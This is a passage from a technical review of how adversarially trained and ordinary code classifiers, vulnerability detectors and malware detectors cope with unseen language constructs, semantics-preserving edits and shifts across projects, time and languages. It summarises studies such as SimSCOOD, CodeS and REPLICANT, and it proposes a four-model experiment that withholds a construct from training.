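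The test set contains only programs that had fooled a model before the extra training, so these percentages started from zero by construction, and almost any retraining would raise them. The comparison doesn't include a model trained further on unaltered programs alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the adversarial examples. The test set also leaves out every program whose original version the model got wrong, which explains how CodeGPT could score 72.1% on attacked programs after scoring only 65.2% on the ordinary test set.

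Training on renamings transferred better in clone detection, where Duan and colleagues also used two more renaming attacks, ITGen and BeamAttack. Models trained on examples from these attacks averaged 77.7% and 75.1%, respectively, on Strike's test set, though their extra training included no structural edits. But Strike also changes names. When Duan and colleagues removed its renaming stage, its average success rate against CodeBERT across the study's three tasks fell from 77.0% to 28.9%, so many of its successful examples probably depend on new names. A model that has learned to ignore names would get some of those right without having learned anything about structure.

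Duan and colleagues fairly describe the overall result as improved performance across attacks. However, Strike includes both renaming and structural edits, so training on it exposes a model to the general kind of change that each of the other attacks makes. The results therefore support training on a wide range of changes, but they provide less evidence about kinds of change that the training left out.

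### How close these tests come to an unseen construct

Adversarial training made Bielik and Vechev's type predictors at most 7 points more robust, even when the test used the same code changes as the training, so there is little reason to expect much improvement on other changes. Still, a failure to transfer to other changes is only indirect evidence about how classifiers handle unseen constructs, for two reasons.

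Most of the test changes in these studies add or rearrange things that are common in ordinary code. Every detector that Risse and Böhme tested had been pre-trained on code with thousands of comments and function calls. When an added comment changes a prediction, the model has probably linked some feature of comments to the label, and that link no longer holds. Adding varied comments to the training data can weaken the link. But a model that was never trained on code containing template literals has no such link to weaken, and may have no useful representation of them.

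Second, each test program is an altered copy of a familiar one, so most of the evidence for the right answer is usually still there. If someone adds an unused variable to a function with a buffer overflow, the overflow and the code around it don't change, so a detector can succeed by ignoring the new variable. But in the second version of `makeId`, the template literal is the returned value, so a type predictor that ignores it misses the most important part of the function.

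Both differences make the altered program the easier case. If a classifier fails on it, there is little reason to expect the classifier to handle new constructs, but success would not show that it can.

### Newer detectors and changes they did not train on

Most detectors in use have had no special training against edits, so any transformation is new to them in this sense. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, applied four structural rewrites to 23,144 functions, one position at a time, and obtained 48,182 altered versions. They tested a selection of fine-tuned detectors, from small code models to large language models. The most damaging rewrite was to negate a condition and swap its two branches, as in this invented example:

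```c
// original
if (len > max) { return -1; }
else { copy(buf, src, len); }

// condition negated, branches swapped
if (!(len > max)) { copy(buf, src, len); }
else { return -1; }
```

Swapping branches reduced performance by 15.8% on average, while splitting a compound condition into separate branches reduced it by only 1.3%. The researchers suggest that swapping has a larger effect because it moves related pieces of code further apart. Removing the line breaks that PDBERT was trained with reduced its performance by about 6.9%. PDBERT is a small model pre-trained to predict dependencies between statements. Replacing all names and strings with placeholders reduced the detectors' performance by only about 1%.

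UniXcoder was the most stable model in these tests, with an average loss of 0.1%. But in Risse and Böhme's experiment on CodeXGLUE, it lost 4.3 points on average, more than any of the other five detectors, and adding a comment lowered its performance far more than theirs. The two experiments used different data sets and different transformations. Li and colleagues' rewrites change conditions and loops, and none of them inserts a comment. UniXcoder's robustness seems to depend on which transformations are tested.

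Another approach is to remove irrelevant code before classification. In *LLMxCPG*, Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) use program analysis to extract the statements relevant to a possible vulnerability. A fine-tuned language model with 32 billion parameters then labels the extract. They tested this method on four of Risse and Böhme's transformations without training on any of them. Removing comments had no effect because the extracts never contain comments. The other three transformations also had little effect on a set of programs written by language models.

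On code from real projects, the results were mixed. In a test with 40 vulnerable and 40 sound functions, inserting dead code reduced the number of vulnerable functions found from 18 to 13. Moving the code into a separate function raised that number to 27 but produced 13 false alarms, up from none. On a larger set, renaming the parameters lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.61. Lekssays and colleagues write that they applied the transformations to the extracts. If so, they inserted the dead code after the extraction that should have removed it, and the test understates what the extraction can do.

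Training can also teach a model to rely on better features without including the tested changes. In *ConceptCoder*, Rahman, Tong and Le (2026) first teach a model to recognise properties of individual statements, such as whether a statement allocates memory, frees it or checks for a null pointer, and then to detect vulnerabilities from those properties. To test robustness, they rename variables and insert unused function calls, taking the names and calls from training programs with the opposite label.

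Nine language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters did very badly on this test after ordinary fine-tuning, with F1 scores between 6 and 30 and an average of about 18. Adding training on properties raised the average to about 26. All nine models improved on the altered programs, so they gained some robustness without training on the tested changes. But their average score was still about 46 points lower than the 72.2 they averaged on unaltered programs. With ordinary fine-tuning, the drop was about 48 points, from 66.3.

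Most of these studies use transformations that researchers found easy to automate. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) instead took transformations from the history of real projects, such as moving repeated statements into a shared helper function, and applied them to whole codebases. They tested AI agents, which can explore a codebase and, unlike classifiers, must produce an input that crashes the program rather than assign a label. The study reports no robustness training for these agents. The agents' average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on the altered code. They included agents built on GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2.

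One of the agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 63.3% of the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 45.0% under synthetic changes such as renaming and dead code, and to 36.8% under natural changes. Telling the agent which transformation to expect helped a lot with the synthetic changes but recovered only 3.5 percentage points on the natural ones, whose details vary between codebases.

Such failures can happen without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues describe two successive versions of Mongoose, a networking library, that behave identically and contain the same vulnerability. In the second version, a developer had moved a few lines into a helper function, which separated two related calls. The agent found the vulnerability in the first version, but in the second it followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

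## Experiments that withhold constructs from training

To study how a model handles an unseen construct, researchers delete every training program that contains the construct, such as an `else`, train on the rest, and test on programs that have it. They have run this experiment and some close variants since 2022, but none of the models they tested had adversarial training or a robustness certificate, and several generate code instead of classifying it.

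The results are still relevant to robust classifiers, whose training data has the same gap whenever no edit in Δ(x) can produce the missing construct.

### Removing one language element

Hajipour, Yu and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *SimSCOOD* (2022, presented at a conference in 2024). They took four models pretrained on large collections of code and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on examples of one task. The task was either code repair, in which the model corrects a faulty Java method, or text-to-code, in which it writes a method from an English description.

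For each task they parsed the programs and picked five language elements that each occurred in about 3% of the fine-tuning data:

- code repair: `while` statements, the type `long`, array creation, `break` and the operator `>=`
- text-to-code: `else`, floating-point types, unary expressions such as `-x`, array access and the constant `true`

In each run, the researchers remove every program that contains a particular element, fine-tune the model on the remaining 97%, and test it only on programs that have the element. In code repair they look for the element in the faulty input, and in text-to-code they look for it in the program the model has to write. In a second run, they put half of the removed programs back, so that the element occurs in about 1.5% of the data.

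An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference program token for token. Each score is a percentage of what the same model gets right when fine-tuned on everything. If that model gets 20 test programs right and the model fine-tuned without `while` gets 5, the score is 25%. The table gives averages over the five elements.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Repair, element removed | Repair, half restored | Text-to-code, element removed | Text-to-code, half restored |
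|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | full | 1.30% | 75.42% | – | – |
| GraphCodeBERT | low-rank | 2.35% | 77.92% | – | – |
| CodeT5 | full | 10.23% | 83.08% | 16.46% | 93.90% |
| CodeT5 | low-rank | 28.78% | 85.82% | 34.81% | 100.0% |
| CodeT5+ | full | 21.41% | 72.83% | 47.95% | 67.21% |
| CodeT5+ | low-rank | 37.14% | 81.01% | 68.97% | 78.54% |
| Code Llama | low-rank | 43.70% | 87.66% | 64.81% | 86.08% |

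All four models date from before 2024. The largest, Code Llama, has 13 billion parameters, and the researchers lacked the resources to fine-tune all four.

A smaller training set doesn't explain the losses. Hajipour and colleagues also deleted 3% of the programs from the middle of the length range, and fully fine-tuned CodeT5 kept 84.10% of its repair score. When they deleted the same amount of data by language element, it kept 10.23%.

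The models' pretraining data had included code with `else` and the other withheld elements, but the models still lost most of their ability to handle these elements when the training examples for the task left them out. Restoring half of the omitted examples recovered most of the score. CodeT5's repair score rose from about a tenth of its full value to over four fifths.

The percentages are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Even after training on everything, CodeT5 correctly repaired only 14.43% of all test programs. If it did equally well on the 3% that contain a given element, that would be about four correct repairs for every 1,000 programs in the test set, so one correct repair more or less changes the relative score a lot. Averaging over five elements reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

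### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the existing weights and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the network's weight matrices, the adapted network uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

The correction is the product BA (up to a scaling constant), where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and r = 16, the correction has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Hajipour and colleagues used r = 16, and the added weights came to less than 1% of the model.

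When trained on all the data, CodeT5 repaired about as many programs after full fine-tuning (14.43%) as with LoRA (14.53%). When an element was withheld, LoRA kept nearly three times as much of the repair score as full fine-tuning did. According to the researchers, frozen weights preserve what the model learned in pretraining, whereas full fine-tuning partly overwrites it. In line with this, the LoRA models wrote the withheld elements more often.

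If they are right, adversarial fine-tuning that updates every weight could carry the same risk. But LoRA is at best a partial remedy, since Code Llama still lost more than half of its repair score.

### From writing code to labelling it

Some of these losses only affect models that write code. In one text-to-code example, the task is to write a method that returns true if a view's layout direction is right-to-left. The reference program first checks that the Android version is recent enough, and returns `false` in an `else` branch if it isn't. Code Llama, fine-tuned on examples without `else`, wrote only the comparison of layout directions. Its method works on recent versions of Android, but it counts as a failure because it doesn't match the reference. A tendency to omit `else` wouldn't hurt a classifier, because a classifier doesn't write code.

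Code repair is closer to classification because the withheld element is in the input. In a published example, the reference solution uses a `while` loop to go through an array, but Code Llama wrote a pair of nested `if` statements instead. The score doesn't show whether the model misread the loop or failed to write one. Fully fine-tuned CodeT5's output still overlapped heavily with the references. Its BLEU score, which measures shared sequences of words, fell only from 89.88 to 83.05. But copying the faulty input unchanged also earns a high BLEU score, so this is weak evidence that the model understood the code.

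The dependence on task-specific examples should carry over to classifiers. Pretraining can give a vulnerability detector a usable representation of a `while` loop, but the detector can learn how loops relate to the label "vulnerable" only from labelled functions. If none of those functions has a loop, the detector has to extrapolate from functions without one.

The size of the loss won't carry over from repair models to detectors. A repair model has to get a whole method right, while a detector with two equally common labels can get half its answers right by guessing. Its accuracy can't fall to 1.3% of normal just because a construct was missing from its training.

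### Elements missing from pretraining

Hajipour and colleagues removed elements only from the fine-tuning data. Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues removed them from the pretraining data as well in *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023). They started with 10 million Java methods, set aside those that used selected library interfaces, and trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on the more than 9 million that remained. The interfaces came from five areas, including security, Android and web programming.

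The model then predicted the next library call in a method. Its first prediction was correct for 72.88% of calls in familiar code and 40.82% of calls to the withheld interfaces, ranging from 23.78% for Android calls to 53.72% for security calls.

Much of that gap may have causes other than unfamiliarity. When Weyssow and colleagues fine-tuned the model on tens of thousands of methods that used the general-purpose interfaces, its accuracy on those calls rose from 49.91% to 57.37%, still 15 points below its accuracy on familiar code. Those calls seem harder to predict even with training, so comparing withheld programs with other programs overstates the effect of withholding. *SimSCOOD* makes the better comparison by testing two models on the same programs.

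A gap in later training data does not always make a model worse at what was left out. *SynthCoder* (2025) gave two code models further training in code completion, with no C# in the additional data. Exact matches on C# still rose from 61.9% to 66.6% for Seed-Coder-8B and from 61.5% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Both models could already complete C# well, and the extra training evidently improved skills that the languages share. The study compared each model with its earlier version, so adding C# examples might have helped even more.

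### Classifiers tested on unusual syntax trees

In *CodeS*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers that take a solution to a programming-contest problem and predict which problem it solves. They built three data sets, each named after its language and number of problems: Python75, Java250-S and Python800-S.

To create a shift in syntax trees, they measured the Robinson–Foulds distance between each program's tree and those of the other solutions to the same problem. Each inner node of a tree groups the leaves below it, and the distance is the number of groupings found in only one of the two trees. They put the programs with the largest average distances in a separate test set and divided the rest between a training set and an ordinary test set. Each problem in Python75 had 732 training programs, 134 ordinary test programs and 134 test programs with unusual trees.

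They built the other shifts similarly. The programmer shift holds out the work of certain programmers, the time shift holds out the newest programs, and the token shift holds out programs whose tokens occur mostly or only in a few files. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the ordinary test set to the shifted one. The convolutional network reads tokens in sequence, while the simple network treats them as an unordered collection.

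| Data set | Classifier | Programmer | Time | Token | Syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python75 | convolutional network | −0.1 | −4.9 | −36.5 | −25.8 |
| Python75 | simple network | −1.1 | −4.2 | −48.9 | −30.1 |
| Python75 | CodeBERT | +0.2 | +1.4 | −1.6 | −12.5 |
| Java250-S | convolutional network | −3.0 | – | −23.2 | −10.8 |
| Java250-S | simple network | −0.8 | – | −41.0 | −25.2 |
| Java250-S | CodeBERT | 0.0 | – | −7.7 | −8.8 |
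| Python800-S | convolutional network | −10.3 | – | −25.4 | −0.1 |
| Python800-S | simple network | −3.9 | – | −36.9 | +1.4 |
| Python800-S | CodeBERT | +0.8 | – | −7.5 | +1.6 |

RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT, the other two pre-trained models in the study, mostly stayed within two points of CodeBERT. (The exception is GraphCodeBERT's result for the token shift on Python800-S, which repeats CodeBERT's syntax-tree figures digit for digit and looks like a copying error.)

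The token shift reduced accuracy most in the two networks without pretraining, although Hu and colleagues draw that conclusion for the models in general. In the pre-trained models, unusual syntax trees reduced accuracy more than unusual tokens did on Python75, and slightly more on Java250-S. Unusual syntax trees raised CodeBERT's error rate on Python75 from 0.5% to 13%, whereas new authors and newer programs had not raised it.

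On Python800-S, however, the syntax-tree shift barely affected accuracy, and four of the five classifiers were slightly more accurate on the unusual programs. The paper doesn't explain why, but the distance measure may be part of the reason. A bigger tree has more groupings, so the "unusual" programs are probably often long ones, and a long solution can contain more clues to the problem it solves.

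The follow-up, *CodeS+* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds shifts based on the complexity of a program's elements, such as the number of nodes in its control-flow graph (a map of the order in which statements can run). Pre-trained classifiers still lost significant accuracy, and remedies based on fine-tuning had limited benefits. These shifts, too, select programs that are more or less complex than usual rather than programs that contain something new.

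### Rare constructs and absent ones

A program can have a very unusual syntax tree even if every construct in it is familiar. The *CodeS* benchmark doesn't record whether its distant programs contain node types missing from the training set, so its results are evidence about rare structures but may not apply to absent ones.

The difference between rare and absent constructs matters because a model can learn from even a few examples. Training minimises the sum of the losses on all training programs. If ten programs in 10,000 contain a template literal, their losses are a small part of that sum, but researchers can give those programs more weight or include them more often. Neither is possible when no program contains one. In a network that learns a vector for each kind of syntax-tree node, the vector for template literals then keeps its random starting values.

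Adversarial training widens this difference because it can turn one program with a template literal into many by renaming variables and adding dead code around the literal.

*Change is Hard* (2023), a study of machine learning in general, likewise separates attributes that are unevenly represented in the training data from attributes that are absent from it. The researchers trained over 10,000 models and found that existing algorithms improved robustness to some kinds of shift but not others.

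Whether a construct is absent depends on the sample as well as on the distribution. If it occurs in a share q of all programs, the chance that n randomly chosen training programs all lack it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

A construct found in one program in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a training set of 1,000 programs, and about a 0.005% chance of being absent from one of 100,000. Collecting more of the same data therefore usually fixes the absence. It doesn't help if the construct appears only in programs outside the distribution's support, the set of programs that have a non-zero chance of appearing. For example, JavaScript written before 2015 contains no template literals, however much of it is collected.

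The half-restored runs in *SimSCOOD* show how much the first examples can matter. Going from 0% to 1.5% of the data recovered far more than going from 1.5% to 3%. But 1.5% of 50,000 programs is 750 examples, and Hajipour and colleagues didn't try one, ten or a hundred, so we don't know how few would have been enough.

A combination can also be absent from training when all its parts are common. *ExeDec* (2023) proposes tests of this for program synthesis, where a model must write a program that meets a specification. One test divides the operations into groups, trains the model on programs that each stay within one group, and then requires programs that mix them. Another, as *Shedding Light in Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (2025) describes it, trains the model on programs that begin with operations from one group and end with operations from the other, and then requires the reverse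 order. A type predictor that has seen template literals in assignments but never after `return` faces a similar problem.

### A synthetic language with a fully known corpus

It is hard to be sure what real code a model has already seen. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a language small enough to list nearly every possible program. Its programs are formulas in one variable, each with at most six operators or functions, drawn from the four arithmetic operators and five functions (sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root). After they removed duplicates and formulas without enough valid outputs, about 7 million programs remained.

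The model, a small transformer trained from scratch, receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write a formula that reproduces them all. Voigt and colleagues measured the syntactic distance between programs by comparing the small pieces that make up their syntax trees, and the semantic distance by comparing the shapes of their graphs.

Their first experiment tests what they call density generalization. Programs from any region of the program space can appear in training, but some kinds are more common in one training set than in another. They drew three training sets of a million programs each: one spread evenly across syntax, one spread evenly across behaviour, and a "diverse" one that covered both. The table gives the share of test programs that the model solved on its first attempt.

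| Training set | Diverse test set | Behaviour test set | Syntax test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| even across syntax | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| even across behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The second experiment tests support generalization. The model trained only on programs from the 80% of the program space nearest its centre, and was tested on unused programs from that region and on programs from the outer 20%. When distance was measured by syntax, first-attempt success fell from 18.8% inside the region to 13.0% outside it, a relative drop of about 30%. With ten attempts, it fell from 41.6% to 30.5%. When distance was measured by semantics, the model solved 13.1% in both regions. It could produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar syntax but had trouble producing unfamiliar syntax.

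Larger models did better in both regions, but the syntactic gap widened. In the shifted tests, the programs a model solved were closer, on average, to its training programs than the ones it failed on.

Rare structure can lower the success rate more than structure outside the support does. The model trained evenly across behaviour solved 9.9% of the diverse test set, while the model trained on diverse data solved 19.3%. A change in frequencies alone therefore halved the success rate, compared with a 30% drop outside the support.

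The 30% figure also lacks a baseline. Voigt and colleagues do not report how well a model trained on the whole space performs on the outer 20%, and those formulas may simply be harder. The split defines "outside the support" as beyond a certain distance from the centre. It does not remove any operator or function from training, so a distant program may be a new arrangement of parts the model was trained on.

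The experiment is also limited as evidence about classifiers, because its model takes a list of numbers as input and so has to generate unfamiliar structures but never has to process one. Its main value is its method, which shows that researchers can know exactly what was in the training data and how far each test program is from it.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have withheld a construct from the training of both a robust code classifier and an ordinary one and then tested them on it. The closest studies test robust models on transformations not used in training. For example, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that adversarial training against one family of transformations did not protect against another.

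One could set up this experiment without much difficulty by removing every program with a template literal from the training data of Bielik and Vechev's type predictor. None of their edits can create a template literal. A pre-trained model would need more care because its pretraining data would have to lack them too.

Two models are not enough. If the robust one did worse on template literals, it might simply be a worse classifier, or template literals might be hard for it even with training. The experiment needs four models, with ordinary and adversarial training each applied to data with and without the construct. To keep the training sets the same size, one would delete an equal number of other programs from the complete set. For each training method m, the cost of withholding the construct is

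$$C_m = A_m^{\text{with}} - A_m^{\text{without}}$$

where both accuracies are on the same test programs, all of which contain template literals. Here are some invented results:

| Training | Accuracy on familiar programs | Template literals, construct in training | Template literals, construct withheld | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 89% | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| adversarial | 88% | 84% | 60% | 24 points |

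In this example, adversarial training makes the performance drop caused by the gap in the data 9 points larger, even though the two classifiers perform almost equally well on everything else.

The comparison has to allow for differences in accuracy on unmodified code, which adversarial training can raise or lower. *CLAWSAT* (2022) reports that standard training gives better results on unmodified code. But in the experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the adversarially trained token network scored 2.9 to 7.5 F1 points higher than its ordinarily trained counterpart on unmodified programs in all four collections.

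The experiment would also need a fairly large test set. With 1,000 test positions and accuracies around 70%, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The difference between the two accuracy losses combines four accuracies, so its margin is roughly ±6 points at 95% confidence if the errors are independent. With 10,000 positions, the margin is about ±2 points. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show how much of the difference is due to chance in training.

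The test programs should include some in which the template literal determines the answer, as when `makeId` returns one, and others in which it is incidental, perhaps part of a log message. A robust model that has learned to ignore irrelevant code might have an advantage on the second kind, so an average over both could hide opposite effects. For models that can abstain, the experiment should count wrong labels and abstentions separately. One could also compare the models' internal representations of familiar and withheld code. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) examines drift in such representations.

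Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) ran a similar experiment on images in *BREEDS*. They trained classifiers on broad categories such as "dog" with some breeds withheld, then tested them on those breeds. Most ordinary models lost more than 30% of their accuracy. Adversarially trained models often kept a larger fraction of theirs, but the improvement was at most a few percentage points.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones on photographs with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The adversarially trained models lost a larger share of their accuracy, apparently because they relied more on features like the background that usually, but not always, go with the right answer. On images with synthetic corruptions such as noise, both groups lost about the same share.

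That suggests the effect of robust training on code classifiers may depend on what the withheld construct disrupts. Robust training might help a little if template literals merely look different from concatenation, but it could hurt if they break a correlation that the robust model relies on.

In the breed experiment, Santurkar and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of each network on images of the missing breeds. The adversarially trained models were then often more accurate than the ordinary ones, and in one task they came close to their original accuracy on familiar breeds. Robust training may therefore help a classifier learn a new construct from examples more than it helps the classifier handle that construct the first time. One could test this in code by restoring the withheld programs a few at a time.

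## Tests on other projects, later software and unfamiliar languages

Real training sets rarely lack a structure entirely, unlike those in experiments that withhold every `while` loop. Software from another project, a later year or another language contains unfamiliar structures in realistic amounts. But it also has new names, new libraries and sometimes different labels, so tests on it are better for measuring the total loss of accuracy in real use than for explaining it.

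Most of these tests involve ordinary classifiers. In malware detection, however, researchers have trained detectors to resist edits and then run them on later, unmodified programs. The training made attacks much less successful but made little difference on the later programs.

### Versions, projects and authors

*Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and Yang, 2021) used seven large Java projects to compare three kinds of change. It tested one network that predicted a method's name from its body and a simpler one that predicted a missing piece of code.

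To test across time, they trained on November 2013 versions of all seven projects and tested on versions from 2016, 2019 and 2021. To test across projects, they trained on one project and tested on another. To test across authors, they trained on files by one Elasticsearch programmer and tested on files by three others. The table shows accuracy on familiar and shifted code, with the largest loss for the tests across time and authors.

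| Change | Method names, familiar | Method names, shifted | Missing code, familiar | Missing code, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 versions to 2021 versions | 30.0% | 29.1% | 45.5% | 44.3% |
| Spring to Gradle | 28.5% | 27.3% | 48.4% | 40.1% |
| Hibernate to Hadoop | 55.0% | 28.4% | 50.8% | 39.2% |
| Presto to Elasticsearch | 47.4% | 20.1% | 50.4% | 40.1% |
| One Elasticsearch author to another | 45.7% | 23.3% | 47.8% | 44.4% |

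The networks lost less than 3% of their original accuracy when tested on software from seven years later, but up to 57% when tested on a different project. Li and colleagues explain that most files in a project stay the same from one version to the next, so the test across time consists largely of code the networks had already trained on. Measuring their accuracy on new code would require scoring only the methods that programmers had added or changed since 2013.

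Tests across programmers suggest that much of the loss in accuracy between projects comes from differences in how individuals write code. A network trained on one Elasticsearch programmer's files named 23.3% of another's methods correctly, hardly more than the 20.1% for a network trained on a different project. But for one of the three other programmers, the loss was only about 1%.

A drop in accuracy on another project might also mean that the second project is harder. Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, avoided this problem by keeping the test functions fixed. They fine-tuned CodeT5 on 32 examples, taken either from the same project as the test functions or from random other projects. On summarising JavaScript functions, the model scored 16.8 with examples from the same project and 5.8 with examples from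 other projects. On writing functions from descriptions, it scored 18.6 and 14.7 respectively. The summaries had to match the programmers' own comments, so the larger gain on summarising may partly come from learning how a project's programmers word their comments.

### Vulnerability detectors on unseen projects

*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) trained simple detectors on functions from FFmpeg and tested them on functions from QEMU. PR-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks vulnerable functions above the rest, was about 0.64 on a random split and 0.43 on QEMU. The 10% of QEMU functions that the best detector ranked as most suspicious contained 10.5% of the vulnerable ones, compared with the 10% expected from picking functions at random.

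Renaming identifiers raised PR-AUC on QEMU by 0.01 to 0.03, which the researchers take as a sign that project-specific names mislead detectors. But the detector that gained most used only code metrics, not tokens, so names can explain at most a small part of the loss in performance.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) separated three kinds of unfamiliarity. Their data were 8,065 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its repaired version. They first set aside whole projects, then vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, and finally groups of similar repairs, so that no test pair belonged to more than one group.

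A fine-tuned CodeBERT labelled both versions correctly in 39.5% of familiar pairs. This share fell to 22.5% for unfamiliar kinds of repair, 19.8% for later vulnerabilities and 18.9% for unseen projects. Independent random guesses would be expected to label both versions correctly in 25% of pairs, so Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that the model systematically misjudges repairs in these unfamiliar settings.

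The model's accuracy on single functions suggests a different explanation. If a is the accuracy and e is the share of pairs with both labels correct, the share with both labels wrong is 1 + e − 2a. The model gave both versions the same label in the remaining pairs.

| Test pairs | Accuracy | Both correct | Both wrong | Same label for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen projects | 51.7% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 65.6% |
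| Later vulnerabilities | 57.4% | 19.8% | 5.0% | 75.2% |

The model usually gave the code the same label before and after the repair, which pushes the share of fully correct pairs below 25% even without any systematic error. When it gave the two versions different labels, the labels were correct in 80% of cases for later vulnerabilities but only 55% for unseen projects. The groups have only about 120 and 150 pairs, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

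The group with unfamiliar repairs comes closest to a test of unseen constructs, because its projects and types of weakness could also occur in training. However, the researchers grouped repairs by the characters in the changed lines, so a repair can be unlike all the others by this measure and still contain only familiar syntax.

Poor training data can cause similar losses. According to *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), a UniXcoder detector trained on the BigVul collection was 77.6% accurate on BigVul's own test set but only 51.9% accurate on an independent benchmark. A different model, trained on a more carefully built collection, scored 58.3% on its own test set and 78.8% on the independent benchmark. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) cites earlier work in which F1 fell from 49% to 9.4% on unseen projects, but reports a drop of only 4–6% for its own model. It attributes the smaller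 drop to pre-training on code and to a clean, diverse and balanced data set.

The share of vulnerable functions in the test set can matter just as much. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), trained detectors had F1 scores between 3.47 and 8.65 out of 100 on later vulnerabilities. Some of them, trained on a collection in which nearly half the functions are vulnerable, flagged almost every function in the new test. Their recall was near 100%, but their precision was about 2%, which gives an F1 of about 4. A detector that flags everything has a precision equal to the share of vulnerable functions, so that share must have been about 2%. If half the functions had been vulnerable, such a detector would have scored 67.

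### Robust malware detectors on later apps

*REPLICANT* (2026) contains the most direct comparison. The researchers trained seven Android malware detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022, with and without adversarial training, and tested them on apps from up to three years later. The apps came from a collection of about 225,000 from Google Play, a tenth of them malicious. In each of 15 rounds of adversarial training, a program learned to modify malware so that a detector missed it, and the researchers added the modified samples to the training set.

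The table gives F1 scores on unmodified apps. The three-year figures are averages over time.

| Detector | First month, ordinary | First month, adversarial | Three years, ordinary | Three years, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 24.7 | 32.2 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 23.9 | 28.5 |
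| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| Average | 80.4 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 |

Over the same period, adversarial training reduced an attack's success rate from 99.9% to 0.1%. It raised the average F1 on later apps by only 2.8 points, and three of the seven detectors got worse. Updating the ordinary detectors with 400 newly labelled apps a month raised their average F1 from 26.7 to 49.8, but the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time.

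The researchers suggest that the extra malware variants created during training help most detectors recognize later malware. Adversarial training may instead have made the detectors more likely to label any app malicious, which could cause more false alarms in the first month and catch more unfamiliar malware later. F1 combines false alarms and missed malware into one score, so it can't show which explanation is right.

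The 0.1% figure also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because that attacking program had learned its strategy before the detectors changed. When the researchers trained new attackers against the hardened detectors, success rates were 9.9% for the kind of attack used in training and 16.3% for another kind. In another test, they gave the defenders only half of the available modifications. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time with that half and 91.3% with the full set. So the training helped little with unfamiliar edits or unmodified later apps.

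A 2025 competition had a similar outcome. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes an entry that passes each app through a sequence of adversarially trained networks. The paper compares it with DREBIN, a standard linear detector. Both were trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on apps from 2020 to 2022.

| Test | DeepTrust | DREBIN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detected, unmodified | 78.3% | 77.3% |
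| Malware detected, up to 25 features changed | 43.3% | 0.5% |
| Malware detected, up to 100 features changed | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Average F1 over time, unmodified apps | 0.782 | 0.793 |

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues fairly point out that their defence barely reduced performance on later apps, but it didn't improve performance there either. Their system also uses softened labels and an anomaly detector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

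The two studies report very different rates of ageing. The linear SVM in *REPLICANT* is the same type of detector as DREBIN, but it averaged 25.8 over three years, while DREBIN scored 79.3 on the same scale. The apps and periods differ, and the labels may too. *REPLICANT* counts an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flag it. Requiring four reduced the share of 2022 malware that detectors missed from 63.8% to 46.9%. Much of the apparent ageing can therefore depend on which apps count as malware.

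*Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) trained a detector on artificial samples meant to resemble malware that had not yet appeared. The improvement was minor on a public data set, but on an internal one the detection rate rose by up to 10% in some cases. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a detector for edited copies of old software, this method prepares it for new software, but it can help only to the extent that the predictions are right.

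### A detector that adapts every month

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* retrains its detector each month on Windows malware from March to May 2024 plus 500 files from the current month, then tests it on the following month. The five tests run from August to December 2024. From July on, 35% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

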